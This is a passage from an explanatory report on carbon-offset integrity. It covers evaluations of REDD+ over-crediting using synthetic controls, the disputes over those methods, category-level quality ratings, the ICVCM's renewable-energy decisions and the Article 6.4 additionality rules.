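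In the second case the credits have used up some good luck, and how much that matters depends on how strict the plan was. Bushnell acknowledges that most people thought the Kyoto targets were so lax that the world needed every tonne of reductions it could get. His more favourable case also doesn't fit the Chinese manufacturers, whose emissions rose relative to those of similar firms.

A larger programme or a tighter cap would not make the Chinese projects a cheap source of emission cuts either. Both remedies work only if the additional projects reduce emissions enough to make up for the free riders. If Chen and colleagues are right that the new equipment led firms to produce and emit more, paying for more of it would raise emissions further.

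## Avoided deforestation: comparing protected forests with similar unprotected ones

Chen and colleagues needed a model to estimate what Chinese factories would have done without the CDM. Forests are easier to study because satellites photograph protected and unprotected land alike, so researchers can see how much forest disappeared from similar places that had no project. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six such evaluations, covering 44 projects that sold credits for preventing deforestation. Most of the projects had slowed deforestation, but together they had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided forest loss as the evaluations support.

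### How a forest project earns credits

These projects are known as REDD+, from "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". Developers typically pay for better monitoring of the forest, or help local people earn a living without clearing it. In 2021, REDD+ projects supplied two thirds of the 228 million non-agricultural land-use credits traded.

Verra certified the projects discussed here. Under its older methods, a developer chose a reference area, measured how quickly that area had lost forest, and used the result to forecast losses in the project area. This forecast became the baseline, usually for ten years. Auditors later checked how much forest the project area had lost, and Verra issued credits for the difference between that loss and the baseline.

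Developers could choose among four such methods. Two required that the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation fall within 10 percent of the range found in the project area. A third allowed 20 percent, and the fourth set no limit. Most also let the developer choose how to extrapolate, for example from an average or a trend. The developer made many of the choices that determined how many credits it received, as with the benchmarks in the CDM's investment test.

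In an invented example, a project covers 20,000 hectares, and its developer forecasts that 800 hectares of forest will be lost in the first five years. Only 200 are lost, so the developer earns credits for saving 600. Whether the developer deserves them depends on how much forest would have been lost without the project.

### Building a synthetic control

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unprotected areas built to resemble the project area. Researchers start with areas of the same size in the same country and compare features such as slope, tree cover and distance to towns. They then use a computer to search for the weights that bring the mix closest to the project area in these features and in forest loss before the project began.

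Suppose the invented project starts at the end of year 10 and there are three unprotected areas to choose from. The table shows the hectares of forest each area has lost since the beginning of year 1:

| Area | Weight | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unprotected area | 50% | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Second unprotected area | 30% | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| Third unprotected area | 20% | 200 | 750 | 1,400 |
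| Synthetic control | | 150 | 400 | 700 |
| Project area | | 150 | 400 | 600 |

By year 5 the synthetic control has lost 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.2 × 200 = 150 hectares, the same as the project area. It also matches in year 10, which none of the three areas does alone. The researchers then keep the weights fixed and compare forest loss after the start date. By year 15 the synthetic control has lost 100 hectares more than the project area, so the project seems to have saved 100 hectares.

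The weights depend only on data from before the project, but the comparison areas' later losses are measured over the same years as the project's. If beef prices fall or the government sends in more police, deforestation should slow in both the project and comparison areas, but a baseline fixed ten years in advance would stay the same.

The example also shows that a project can reduce deforestation and still receive far too many credits. In the notation of the first section, the baseline B is 800 hectares of loss after the start date, the actual loss A is 200, and the counterfactual C is about 300. The project reduced deforestation by C − A, or about 100 hectares, which is about a third of the counterfactual loss. But its developer earned credits for B − A, or 600 hectares.

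Researchers can use this method even when they have only one project to study. That makes it tempting for AI pledges too, although there may not be enough comparable developers who have stayed out of them (see the later section on this).

### Placebo tests and the quality of the fit

A gap of 100 hectares could be due to chance. To check, researchers run placebo tests, repeating the whole procedure on each unprotected area as if a project had started there. Since no project did, any gaps they find are noise. If nearly all the placebo gaps are smaller than 60 hectares, a gap of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance. If many are as large as 150, the project's effect is too small to tell apart from noise, though it may still be real.

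The result also depends on how well the synthetic control fits. Researchers can check this by building one from the first half of the pre-project years and seeing whether it still follows the project area in the second half. If the two diverge before the project starts, a gap after the start date is only weak evidence that the project reduced deforestation.

### What the first evaluations found

In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), West, Börner and colleagues compared 12 projects with rural properties. By Verra's count, they found a reduction in only a third of the projects. Brazil's government had sharply reduced deforestation in the Amazon between 2004 and 2012. Many of the project baselines relied on the high losses before 2004, so developers probably earned credits for forest that the government had saved.

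West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, then studied projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia, where deforestation had not fallen nearly as much. For each project, they placed 1,000 circles of the same size at random around the country and kept those whose surroundings had lost forest at a similar rate to the project's.

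In the version published in *Science*, 8 of 26 project sites showed some evidence of less deforestation, up from 6 in the preprint. Eighteen projects had published enough information for the researchers to count credits. CIFOR, a forestry research centre where one of the authors works, reported that only 5.4 million of the 89 million credits expected from these projects, or 6.1 percent, probably represented real cuts. According to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), 68 percent of the credits came from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation. West and colleagues assumed that none of those credits represented real cuts. This makes 6.1 percent a somewhat harsh estimate, because a project can save some forest without passing a placebo test.

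The results were best in Peru. The preprint estimated that Peruvian projects saved an average of 686 or 1,269 hectares a year, depending on the comparison areas. Under the projects' baselines, the predicted loss without protection was 3,661 hectares a year.

Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, seemed to reach a more positive conclusion. They sampled squares about 30 metres wide from each of 40 projects in nine countries. They matched each square with an unprotected one in the same country and type of forest, with a similar elevation, slope, and distance from towns and recent clearings. Over five years, deforestation was 47 percent lower in the projects, and 34 of the 40 had reduced it.

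Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found reduced deforestation in 11 of the 12 Brazilian projects, far more than West and colleagues had. They attribute the difference to method. They followed only forest still standing when a project began, while West and colleagues compared whole properties and matched them on past forest loss.

However, the 47 percent is a reduction from a low rate, since the matched squares outside the projects lost only 0.36 percent of their forest a year. All 40 projects together saved 66,754 hectares in five years, about 0.8 percent of their area and less than the size of one typical project. Verra welcomed this study as mostly reliable and quoted the 47 percent, but that figure doesn't show whether the developers had claimed the right amount. Julia Jones, who worked on both this study and the 2026 review, told the University of Cambridge that "bad credits" need not mean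 "bad projects".

### The dispute over comparison areas

Critics objected most strongly to the random circles. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some projects in Peru and all those in Colombia had comparison areas on the other side of the Andes, with different crops, diseases and markets. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one was on a Verra advisory group. In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, Verra added that each synthetic control used only one to nine circles and did not account for local farming practices or access to markets.

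In one badly matched case, a project in Congo covered dense rainforest, but three of its four comparison areas were mostly savanna and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. Although the project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, none of the comparison areas was in a logging concession, so their forest losses were poor evidence of what the loggers would have done.

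Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, defended the method, arguing that a distant area can be a good comparison if its rate and pattern of forest loss match the project's. It conceded that this works only as long as the past predicts the future. That condition fails for the Congo project, because no one can tell from a forest's past losses that loggers are about to arrive. Verra's rules make the problem worse by crediting only forest that has stood for at least ten years, which leaves few past losses to match. West and colleagues therefore used losses in the surrounding 10 kilometres, although Verra replied that these are often low too.

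The synthetic controls also matched the projects less closely than they appeared to. West and colleagues accepted a synthetic control if, at the end of the check, its deforestation differed from the project's by no more than 0.5 percent of the project's area. For the invented project, that allows an error of 100 hectares, as large as the whole estimated saving. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one of them. When they removed the filter for similar surroundings, the result for seven sites reversed. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its synthetic control to 2,500 hectares more. Conclusions about individual projects therefore need a lot of caution.

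But being closer did not by itself make the developers' own reference areas better. Swinfield and colleagues describe a Peruvian project whose reference area was next to it. The average travel time to the nearest healthcare, their measure of remoteness, was 14 hours from the reference area and 26 hours from the project. The reference area had also already lost more of its forest. Across 17 projects with published maps, reference areas were usually easier to reach and less forested than the projects.

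The developer Permian Global objected that West and colleagues had not shown synthetic controls to be more accurate than developers' baselines. Nobody can show this directly, since both are estimates of the deforestation that would have happened without the project. Swinfield and colleagues answer that researchers have tested this kind of method on simulated landscapes, where they know the true rate of deforestation, and found it reliable.

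Every outside study may also miss some local threat, such as insecure land rights, that leads people both to clear forest and to set up projects there. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. They compared it with travel time to the nearest town, the most influential factor they could measure. Their estimate already exceeded the developer's claim in 5 of 23 projects. A missing factor as strong as travel time would raise that number to 10, one twice as strong to 15, and one three times as strong to 17.

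The result is less one-sided than the paper's title, because a factor twice as strong as travel time would be enough to defend about two thirds of the projects. But the same kind of factor would have to be that strong across many projects and always make developers look worse than they were. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues know of no factor that strong.

Spillovers would usually make these studies overstate a project's success. Farmers driven out of one forest by a project may clear another, and if they move into a comparison area, its losses rise and the project looks better by comparison. The 2022 study left out comparison land within 10 kilometres of a project and found no general rise in deforestation within that distance, but it could not trace effects that travelled further through timber or food markets.

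### Errors in the forest maps

West and colleagues measured deforestation with Global Forest Change, a worldwide satellite map whose makers warn against using it to calculate areas directly. Mitchard and colleagues showed how its errors could hide a project's effect. Suppose the map detects a share d of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share f of standing forest as cleared. In an area of S hectares that loses L hectares, the map shows a loss of:

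dL + f(S − L)

For two areas of the same size, the difference on the map is then the real difference multiplied by (d − f). In one study of drier African forests, d was 0.19 and f was 0.08, so a real saving of 100 hectares would appear as only 11. For wet tropical forests, the map's makers reported 0.83 and 0.002, so the same saving would appear as about 83 hectares.

According to Verra, West and colleagues justified the map by saying that they had used it for both the projects and the comparison areas. This answer is incomplete because, as the formula shows, identical errors in both places still shrink the measured difference between them. That they found no effect in Tanzania and Zambia is therefore only weak evidence that the projects there had none. In wet forests the correction is much smaller and doesn't explain most of the over-crediting.

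Swinfield and colleagues tested a related claim, that global maps miss deforestation that developers' own maps would detect. In 36 project areas, a European Union map of moist tropical forests showed a median loss of 0.26 percent a year, compared with 0.17 percent on the developers' maps. They couldn't repeat the check for reference areas, because developers rarely reported losses there. The result also doesn't rule out missed deforestation on the map that West and colleagues used. But studies based on the European map also found over-crediting, so the choice of map can't fully explain that finding.

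### How many credits the evidence supports

Mitchard and colleagues also found two errors in the calculation of the 6.1 percent. West and colleagues had compared real savings with the 89 million credits developers expected, although the projects had issued only about 65 million. West and colleagues had also underestimated the carbon in each hectare saved. Correcting both errors would raise the supported share to 9.8 percent.

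Verra stresses that it issues credits only after auditors have checked the results, never based on a developer's prediction. This is true of the remaining forest, which auditors can verify, but the baseline is still the developer's own forecast.

The critics' complaint about the sample was fair in 2023. West and colleagues covered 24 of the 103 REDD+ projects registered with Verra, all from six countries they had picked. Later evaluations cover more projects. Tang and colleagues' *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (2025) compares 52 projects in 12 countries with carefully chosen areas outside them. It reports larger benefits than earlier studies did, but fewer than 20 percent of the projects met their targets. Asianet Newsable's *Study reveals most forest-based carbon credits lack real climate impact* gives the number of credits.

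| Evaluation | Projects compared with their claims | Claimed | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, published version | 18 | 89 million credits expected | 5.4 million credits | 6% |
| Tang and colleagues | 52 | 228 million credits | 35 million credits | 15% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | 123,099 hectares | 31,822 hectares | 26% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 10.7 hectares for each one saved | 1 hectare | 9% |

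Probst and colleagues, covered in the next section, put the share at 25 percent. Part of the spread comes from a few very large projects. When Swinfield and colleagues left out the nine biggest issuers, over-crediting fell from 10.7 times to about 4 times. Two projects accounted for nearly half of the hectares claimed in the 2026 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues. A few developers claimed too little, including two in Madagascar and one in Peru in the Swinfield review.

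These estimates are not independent. They cover many of the same projects, and West and Guizar-Coutiño both helped write the 2026 review, which includes their own earlier results. Tang's team, based mainly at a laboratory in Guangdong, was largely separate, so its agreement that over-crediting is widespread counts for more.

### Why the baselines were too high

West and colleagues suggest three explanations for the high baselines. Developers may have made honest mistakes by extrapolating from severe past losses. The baselines also stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed. Finally, developers may have inflated the baselines to sell more credits.

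Swinfield and colleagues tried to measure the sources of the error. In the 17 projects with enough data, the developers had claimed to prevent a median loss of 0.95 percent of the forest a year, but the outside evaluations supported only 0.18 percent. Using the developers' reference areas instead of the matched ones accounted for about 57 percent of the gap, and the forecasting models accounted for about 78 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the developers' maps seem to have detected less deforestation, which lowered their claims. The shares are rough because there were so few projects. Deforestation was 1.7 times as high in the reference areas as in the matched areas, but even that difference was not statistically significant.

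Developers also benefited from being able to choose between methods. For most projects, a different approved method, or the same one with different settings, could have produced a more credible baseline. In four projects, one of Verra's methods gave results close to the outside evaluations. A developer could therefore follow the rules and still receive far too many credits, so over-crediting alone doesn't prove dishonesty.

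### Baselines from regional data

Verra's newer method, VM0048, no longer lets developers choose the reference area. Independent data providers calculate the average yearly forest loss across a whole region over the previous five or six years. Part of that loss can then be allocated to each project using a map of deforestation risk. Verra has also shortened how long a baseline lasts, from ten years to six.

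If the region around the hypothetical project has been losing 6,000 hectares a year, and the map places 1 percent of that loss inside the project, the baseline is 60 hectares a year. Over five years, the baseline is 300 hectares, which matches the synthetic control estimate and is far below the developer's figure of 800. The developer can no longer raise the baseline by choosing a more threatened area for comparison.

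But the baseline is still a forecast. Suppose the government halves deforestation throughout the region just after the project begins. Without the project, the area would then lose 150 hectares in five years. Even if the project achieves nothing, the developer earns credits for the other 150 hectares in the baseline, much as developers in Brazil did after 2004. Swinfield and colleagues cite evidence that actual losses in regions without such schemes have differed from forecasts by as much as 100 percent.

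Some of these errors would cancel out if regions joined at random. But a government that expects deforestation to fall has more reason to join, which is the adverse selection described in the previous section. It might also let people clear more forest beforehand to raise its baseline. The risk maps that divide a region's losses among projects are the same kind of forecast that went wrong under the old methods.

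Swinfield and colleagues would instead issue credits only after comparing a project with similar unprotected forest over the same years. This need not delay payment, since auditors already have to wait to measure how much forest a project has lost. Verra has adopted synthetic controls for projects that improve the management of existing forests. Developers of avoided-deforestation projects would not know in advance how many credits to expect, and West and colleagues warn that someone could damage the comparison areas to make a project look better. Suitable comparison areas might also run out during a long project. Developers would receive far fewer credits, so Swinfield and colleagues expect that buyers would have to pay more for each one for projects to cover their costs.

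## Judging whole categories instead of single projects

Building a fair comparison for every forest project takes satellite data and years of waiting, and the CDM's tests of single projects let many free riders through. A regulator can instead accept or reject whole types of project. If hardly any wind farms need credits and nearly all landfill gas projects do, it can reject the wind farms and accept the landfill projects without studying each one's profit forecasts. This saves a lot of work, but it makes sense only if a project's type is a good guide to whether it needs credits.

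### How much quality differs by type

The best evidence comes from Probst and colleagues, whose literature search returned nearly 65,000 publications. They kept 14 studies, covering 2,346 projects, that compared credited projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land outside the scheme. Another 51 studies looked at similar work that earned no credits, and the researchers used these only to help explain their results. For six project types, they could estimate what share of the credits represented real cuts:

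| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Projects behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | 1,494 |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% | 106 |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | 52 |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) | 16% | 5, together with HFC-23 |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | 48 |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | 5, together with SF6 |

Overall, they put the real share at less than 16 percent. (Their totals, 812 million empty credits out of 972 million, work out at 16.5 percent.) The calculation for each project is:

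real share = additionality × tonnes cut / credits issued

Additionality here is a number from 0, for a free rider, to 1, for a fully additional project. A low score can come from free riders, over-crediting or both. The score for Chinese wind farms depends entirely on additionality. HFC-23 projects were probably all additional, but they lost about a third of their score because factories produced extra waste gas so they could destroy it. The larger of the two cookstove studies did not examine additionality, so the 11 percent mostly measures over-crediting. The overall figure therefore does not mean that 84 percent of projects would have gone ahead without credits.

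The difference matters to a regulator deciding which project types to exclude, because better measurement cannot make a free rider additional but can reduce over-crediting. Among the cookstove methodologies, for example, the one with the lowest risk meters fuel use directly, while the others rely on occasional surveys or on kitchen tests in which people may cook differently because they are being watched.

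The zeros are probably too low, because Probst and colleagues entered 0 percent wherever a study found no statistically significant effect, even though a small effect could have gone undetected. The six types also account for only 19 percent of all credits issued. The researchers found no suitable studies of waste management or industrial manufacturing, so the average doesn't cover landfill gas, which may be one of the better types.

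Projects of the same type also vary. In the American forests, companies that manage timberland for investors cut their harvests after joining, but other owners harvested more, and the two effects cancelled out. *Renewable-Energy Carbon Credits Losing Steam* (2024), by the financial data firm MSCI, reports the firm's ratings of more than 1,700 projects. Of the renewable energy projects, 78 percent scored below three out of five, compared with 30 percent of all other projects. A project's type is clearly informative, but a rule that excluded all renewable energy would also exclude the 22 percent that scored three or higher.

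### The Cames ratings and the industry's reply

Cames and colleagues covered more project types than Probst and colleagues, but relied on expert judgment rather than measurements. They studied the CDM's rules and samples of project files, then rated how likely each type was to be additional and not over-credited. The 85 percent figure in the first section is the share of projects whose type they rated as having a low likelihood. Those projects accounted for 73 percent of the credits that the CDM could have issued from 2013 to 2020. The 2 percent of projects rated as having a high likelihood accounted for 7 percent.

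They judged wind power, hydropower, waste heat recovery, fuel switching and efficient lighting unlikely to be additional. They placed biomass power in the middle because its additionality depended heavily on local conditions, and they judged projects that captured methane from landfills or coal mines very likely to be additional. Much of this pattern follows from what a project can sell besides credits. A wind farm earns most of its income from electricity, while an operator that simply burns off landfill gas can sell only credits.

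A project with a low likelihood rating may still be sound. If 850 of every 1,000 projects are rated low and one in five of those is sound, then 170 sound projects have a low rating. The ratings can't show whether the true proportion is one in five or one in fifty.

The International Emissions Trading Association, an industry group, rejected the study's conclusions. In a letter to two of the researchers, IETA (2017) called the work a flawed "desk review" with little input from the people behind the CDM's more than 7,000 projects. In its experience, good projects in developing countries often stalled even when they looked profitable, because of practical obstacles and a bias towards conventional energy. It added that many planned projects had stalled once the CDM market declined, which suggested that they had needed the credits. The dispute led Germany's environment ministry to have other experts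 review the study, according to Carbon Mechanisms.

The argument about stalled projects is reasonable, but the letter gives no figures, and a fair count would also include projects that went ahead without credits. In India, developers built at least 124 wind farms after failing to get credits for them. Practical obstacles do exist, but Schneider's review of early project files found that developers often claimed them without evidence.

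The two sides were closer on what to do next. Cames and colleagues wanted to limit credits to project types likely to be additional. IETA wanted to replace case-by-case tests with standardized baselines built on positive lists and performance benchmarks.

### Positive and negative lists

A positive list names the project types that a regulator treats as additional without individual proof. The CDM had such lists for small and very small projects. For renewable power, the criteria included a market share below 3 percent and a cost at least 50 percent above that of fossil fuel power. If hardly anyone builds a technology and it costs far more than the alternative, few of its developers are likely to be free riders. Listings expired after three years because a technology can become cheaper and more common.

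Even three years can be too long. Suppose fossil power costs €60 per megawatt-hour, so a technology must cost at least €90 to qualify, and solar power goes on the list at €100. If the cost of solar falls by 15 percent a year, it will be €85 after one year and €61 after three. By then, the regulator will have accepted solar projects automatically for more than two years after solar stopped meeting the criterion.

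A positive list also can't remove any free riders if developers of unlisted projects can still take the ordinary test. Suppose 400 developers apply with off-grid solar projects, 90 percent of which are additional, and 600 apply with wind farms, 20 percent of which are additional. The ordinary test passes 80 percent of additional projects and 40 percent of free riders. The table compares three sets of rules:

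| Rules | Additional projects approved | Free riders approved | Additional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test for everyone | 384 | 208 | 65% |
| Solar passes automatically, ordinary test for wind | 456 | 232 | 66% |
| Solar passes automatically, no credits for wind | 360 | 40 | 90% |

Under the positive list, every solar project passes, including those that would have failed the test. The list therefore admits 72 more projects that are additional and 24 more free riders. To reduce free riders, the regulator needs a negative list of project types that can't earn credits. Excluding wind removes 192 free riders, but it also removes 96 wind farms that are additional and would have passed the test.

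The table leaves out one advantage of positive lists, which is that they make applying cheaper and so discourage fewer developers whose projects are additional. (A later section considers whether a similar list could work for AI safety measures.)

Registries have used negative lists too. Verra excluded most renewable energy projects in 2019, except in the least developed countries, and Gold Standard introduced similar limits. Developers in other countries could still try another registry. Probst and colleagues point out that newer programmes, such as the Qatar-based Global Carbon Council, kept accepting wind farms. A negative list therefore works better when a body above the registries enforces it, or when buyers refuse the excluded credits.

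### Standardized baselines

A regulator can also set one baseline for a whole country or industry, so that developers don't each calculate their own. This might be the average emissions from a megawatt-hour of a country's electricity, or the amount of firewood a typical household burns. A standardized baseline saves developers money and, if it is mandatory, stops them from picking convenient assumptions.

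When a standardized baseline is optional, developers can choose whichever baseline earns them more credits. Suppose two developers each hand out 10,000 efficient cookstoves. The first developer's stoves each save 1.5 tonnes a year and the second's save 2.5 tonnes, so together they save 40,000 tonnes a year. The standardized baseline assumes that each stove saves 2 tonnes. If both developers must use it, they receive 40,000 credits in total, which is correct even though one gets too many and the other too few. If each may use its own survey instead, the first developer takes the standard figure and earns 20,000 credits, while the second uses its survey and earns 25,000. Together they receive 5,000 credits too many, even though the standard figure was accurate on average and both surveys were honest.

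Making the baseline compulsory doesn't fully solve the problem if taking part is still voluntary. California's protocol for improved forest management, which accounts for more than three quarters of such credits worldwide, often set the baseline at the average carbon stored per hectare in that type of forest in the region. Suppose the average was 100 tonnes. An owner whose forest already held 120 could earn credits for the extra 20 without changing anything, while an owner with 80 would have to add 20 before earning any. Probst and colleagues describe a study of 90 of these projects that found loggers had been taking less timber from the enrolled land for decades before the projects began.

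### The Integrity Council refuses renewable energy

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), a nonprofit that sets quality standards for credits, made the largest recent decision about a whole category. In August 2024 it announced that credits from eight renewable energy methodologies could not carry its Core Carbon Principles label. The ICVCM does not assess individual projects, and a credit can carry the label only if the ICVCM has approved both its registry and its methodology.

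ICVCM's *Carbon credits from current renewable energy methodologies will not receive high-integrity CCP®* lists six methodologies in the grid-connected category. Two were for large and small power plants, three for burning biomass, and one for geothermal heating. Two more, outside that category, were for rural mini-grids and for people who generate their own electricity off the grid. Together the eight covered about 236 million unused credits, or 32 percent of the voluntary market. Carbon Market Watch's *Hidden in plain sight* (2024), published two months earlier, estimated that renewable energy made up 35 percent of a surplus of about 829 million credits.

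All eight methodologies came from the CDM. Some were about 20 years old, and renewable power had become much cheaper since they were written. According to ICVCM's *Observations in relation to category assessment renewable energy* (2024), the Council refused them mainly because nobody could reliably use them to determine which projects were additional. The Council lacked confidence in five CDM tools because they did not always require enough evidence. These included the step-by-step additionality tool described earlier and the tools behind the CDM's positive lists. The Council accepted that some projects might be additional even where most renewable power could compete without credits.

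It also had two concerns about over-crediting. The first was that some permitted calculations of the grid emission factor, the estimated tonnes of emissions a project avoids per megawatt-hour it supplies, were not cautious enough. The second was "suppressed demand". A poor village may have few emissions to cut because it can't afford much fuel, so some methodologies let developers assume that, without the project, villagers would have used enough fuel to meet their basic needs. If a village emits 20 tonnes a year and the assumed baseline is 100, a solar mini-grid could earn 100 credits for cutting 20 tonnes.

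Poor countries have good reasons to want this. In *The Least Developed Countries Report 2024*, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, sees considerable potential in suppressed demand for countries where many people lack basic services such as electricity. The extra credits would bring in money for people who need it. But if a company uses them as offsets, it emits 80 tonnes with no matching cut, unless the village would soon have burned that much fuel anyway. A grant could pay for the same mini-grid without this problem.

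The registries objected to the decision. According to Eco-Business' *No high integrity label for carbon credits based on current renewable energy*, Gold Standard wanted assessors to judge additionality project by project, because renewable energy still faced financial and technical barriers in many places. Verra argued that in the least developed countries, credits could still determine whether a country built new coal plants or clean energy. Verra also wrote that the Council had acknowledged many renewable projects were "likely additional", which is a stronger claim than the Council's "some activities might be additional". GOGLA (2025), the trade association for off-grid solar, later asked for a clear and harmonised way to confirm that its members' projects were additional.

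Gold Standard's request only works if someone has a reliable test for individual projects, and the Council had refused the methodologies because it thought they lacked one. Gold Standard also argued that older credits should only have to meet the standards of their time. This is fair to developers who followed the rules, but it doesn't help a buyer tell whether a credit represents a real cut in emissions.

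Buyers already had doubts about renewable energy credits. Changemakr Asia's *Renewable-energy carbon credits rejected by high-integrity scheme* reported that they sold for an average of $2, less than half the price of credits from projects that protected forests, dealt with methane or saved energy. Some large companies kept buying them, including Audi, which used nearly 100,000 credits from an Indian solar project to describe its handover of electric cars to customers as "CO2 neutral".

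### What the Council has approved since

ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions* reported in May 2026 that the Council had approved 40 methodologies and refused 25. About 107 million credits could carry the label, up from 27 million in August 2024. The approved methodologies include Verra's new avoided-deforestation methodology, which uses regional baselines.

Many of these decisions approve only part of a project type. The Council endorsed three cookstove methodologies, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *Carbon project developers applaud ICVCM’s cookstove methodology advancements* reported, but refused others with a record of heavy over-crediting. Under one landfill methodology, it approved only projects that generate no electricity or at most 10 megawatts, presumably because larger plants earn more from selling power. It approved the repair of leaking gas pipelines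 for only one crediting period, as a stopgap until governments regulate the leaks.

The Council has also withheld the label from 58.4 million credits for areas with a lot of forest and little deforestation. The programme behind them must first require evidence that the future threat is much greater than past losses suggest. In another batch of decisions, the Council approved three methodologies, two with conditions, according to ESG Post's *ICVCM approves new reforestation, rice methane and forest carbon methodologies*.

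ICVCM approved renewable power in 2026, after Verra rewrote the main grid methodology. Developers now have to pass a legal test, an investment analysis and a common-practice test, and can no longer rely on barriers to show additionality. ICVCM's *Observations in relation to category assessment renewable energy* (2026) adds that the common-practice test must take account of recent construction, which Cames and colleagues had recommended ten years earlier. The approval did not give the label to any of the credits refused in 2024.

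Verra also drew up a new list of countries where developers can use the methodology for wind, solar or geothermal power. Verra (2026) expects the list to open the methodology to regions that carbon markets had neglected. A project in a listed country still has to pass all the tests, so the list works mainly as a negative list that excludes other countries. According to Verra's summary of the consultation, one company opposed the expansion, arguing that most grid-connected renewables now make financial sense without credits.

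The Council's decision of 30 April (ICVCM, 2026) also requires a benchmark analysis to show that credits decisively improve a project's finances and raise its return to at least the benchmark. This reverses the CDM Board's 2005 ruling that a project only had to be unattractive without credits. The Karnataka wind farm that Schneider described could not have met the new condition, because its reported return fell short of its benchmark even with credits.

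Whether the invented wind farm from the section on the CDM tool passes now depends on the price of credits. At €10 a credit, its return is above the 8 percent benchmark, so it passes. At €2, close to the 2024 market price, its return is 6.9 percent, so it fails. It needs a price of about €7 to pass.

The new condition excludes projects that credits could not have made viable, but it also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the credit price they expect. Some Chinese wind developers assumed very high prices even though this could not help them pass the CDM's official test. Under the new condition, a high forecast can help a project pass, so validators will need to check price forecasts as carefully as building costs.

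## The Article 6.4 mechanism: baselines below business as usual, and discounting

The UN's rules for the Article 6.4 mechanism, the CDM's successor under the Paris Agreement, test individual projects more strictly than the CDM did. They also set baselines below business as usual, so an additional project should earn fewer credits than the tonnes it cuts. The uncredited tonnes can make up for some of the free riders that the tests miss.

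### What the additionality standard requires

The mechanism's Supervisory Body, the counterpart of the CDM's Executive Board, adopted an additionality standard in February 2025. The current version, UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, took effect on 21 May 2026. To be additional, a project must cut emissions by more than the law requires, must not lock in polluting technology, and must be one that would not have happened without the mechanism's incentives.

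The standard drops most of the CDM's exceptions for national policies, including the E- rule for subsidies that favour clean technology. Developers now have to count subsidies, taxes and laws of any date. The only exception is for laws that name the mechanism as a means of carrying them out. A government that wants both a methane law and the credits can therefore write the mechanism into the law. It then has less reason to delay the law, but it may be hard to tell whether the law would have worked without the credits.

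A wind farm can also fail the legal test because of a quota. Suppose a government auctions subsidies for 500 megawatts of wind power, and a 50-megawatt farm wins a place. If its developer had not bid, another would have won those 50 megawatts, and the country would still have gained 500. The UNFCCC methodology *Electricity generation from renewable sources connected to an electricity system*, in force since July 2026, therefore excludes power plants supported through such auctions. It also ends crediting on the day a new relevant legal requirement applies.

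The lock-in condition is separate from the question of what would have happened anyway. A factory might install an efficient gas boiler only because of credits and then burn gas in it for thirty years. That project could fail the lock-in condition even if it passed every other test. Methodologies may assume that equipment lasting ten years or less carries no lock-in risk, but methodologies that make this assumption expire by the end of 2030.

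The default way to show that a project needs credits is an investment analysis. Barrier analysis is mainly for projects in households, such as efficient cookstoves, and for small organisations that normally can't get loans or public finance. Methodology developers can argue for using it elsewhere, but must show that the barriers would stop the project. Both analyses also require a common-practice test.

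### Rules that respond to the CDM's failures

Some CDM developers gave their banks different figures from the ones in their project files. A developer's investment analysis must now be consistent with what its management and its investors or lenders saw when the project started. The rule is strong because a developer that understates its profits to the validator must also understate them to its bank, but it is weaker for a company that pays for the project itself.

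The standard also changes how the benchmark is chosen. If other companies could build the project, the developer must use either its own required return or the normal cost of capital for that kind of project, whichever is lower. Suppose the developer of the invented wind farm from the section on the CDM tool is a state-owned utility that requires a return of only 5 percent. The farm returns 6.4 percent without credits, so it would have passed against China's usual benchmark of 8 percent. Under the new rule the benchmark is at most 5 percent, so the farm fails the test.

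Developers must support any barrier they claim with credible evidence, such as independent studies or market data; anecdotes don't count. If the barrier is a cost, such as a high interest rate, it belongs in the investment analysis. Developers must also test the project as a whole. A landfill operator can't show that burning off its methane depends on credits if it also plans to sell electricity from the gas at a profit.

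When public funding for a project is worth more than its expected income from credits, the developer must show that the government would not have filled the remaining funding gap itself. This is close to the question behind the dispute over Chinese wind tariffs, and it will probably be just as hard to answer.

For some standardised products, such as electricity, a methodology can replace the investment, barrier and common-practice tests with a performance threshold, for example a limit on emissions per unit of output. A project that passes the threshold must have at least a 90 percent probability of being additional. That requirement is hard to meet when most applicants are free riders, and it is hard to prove that a threshold meets it. The standard requires a measured link between performance and additionality only "where possible".

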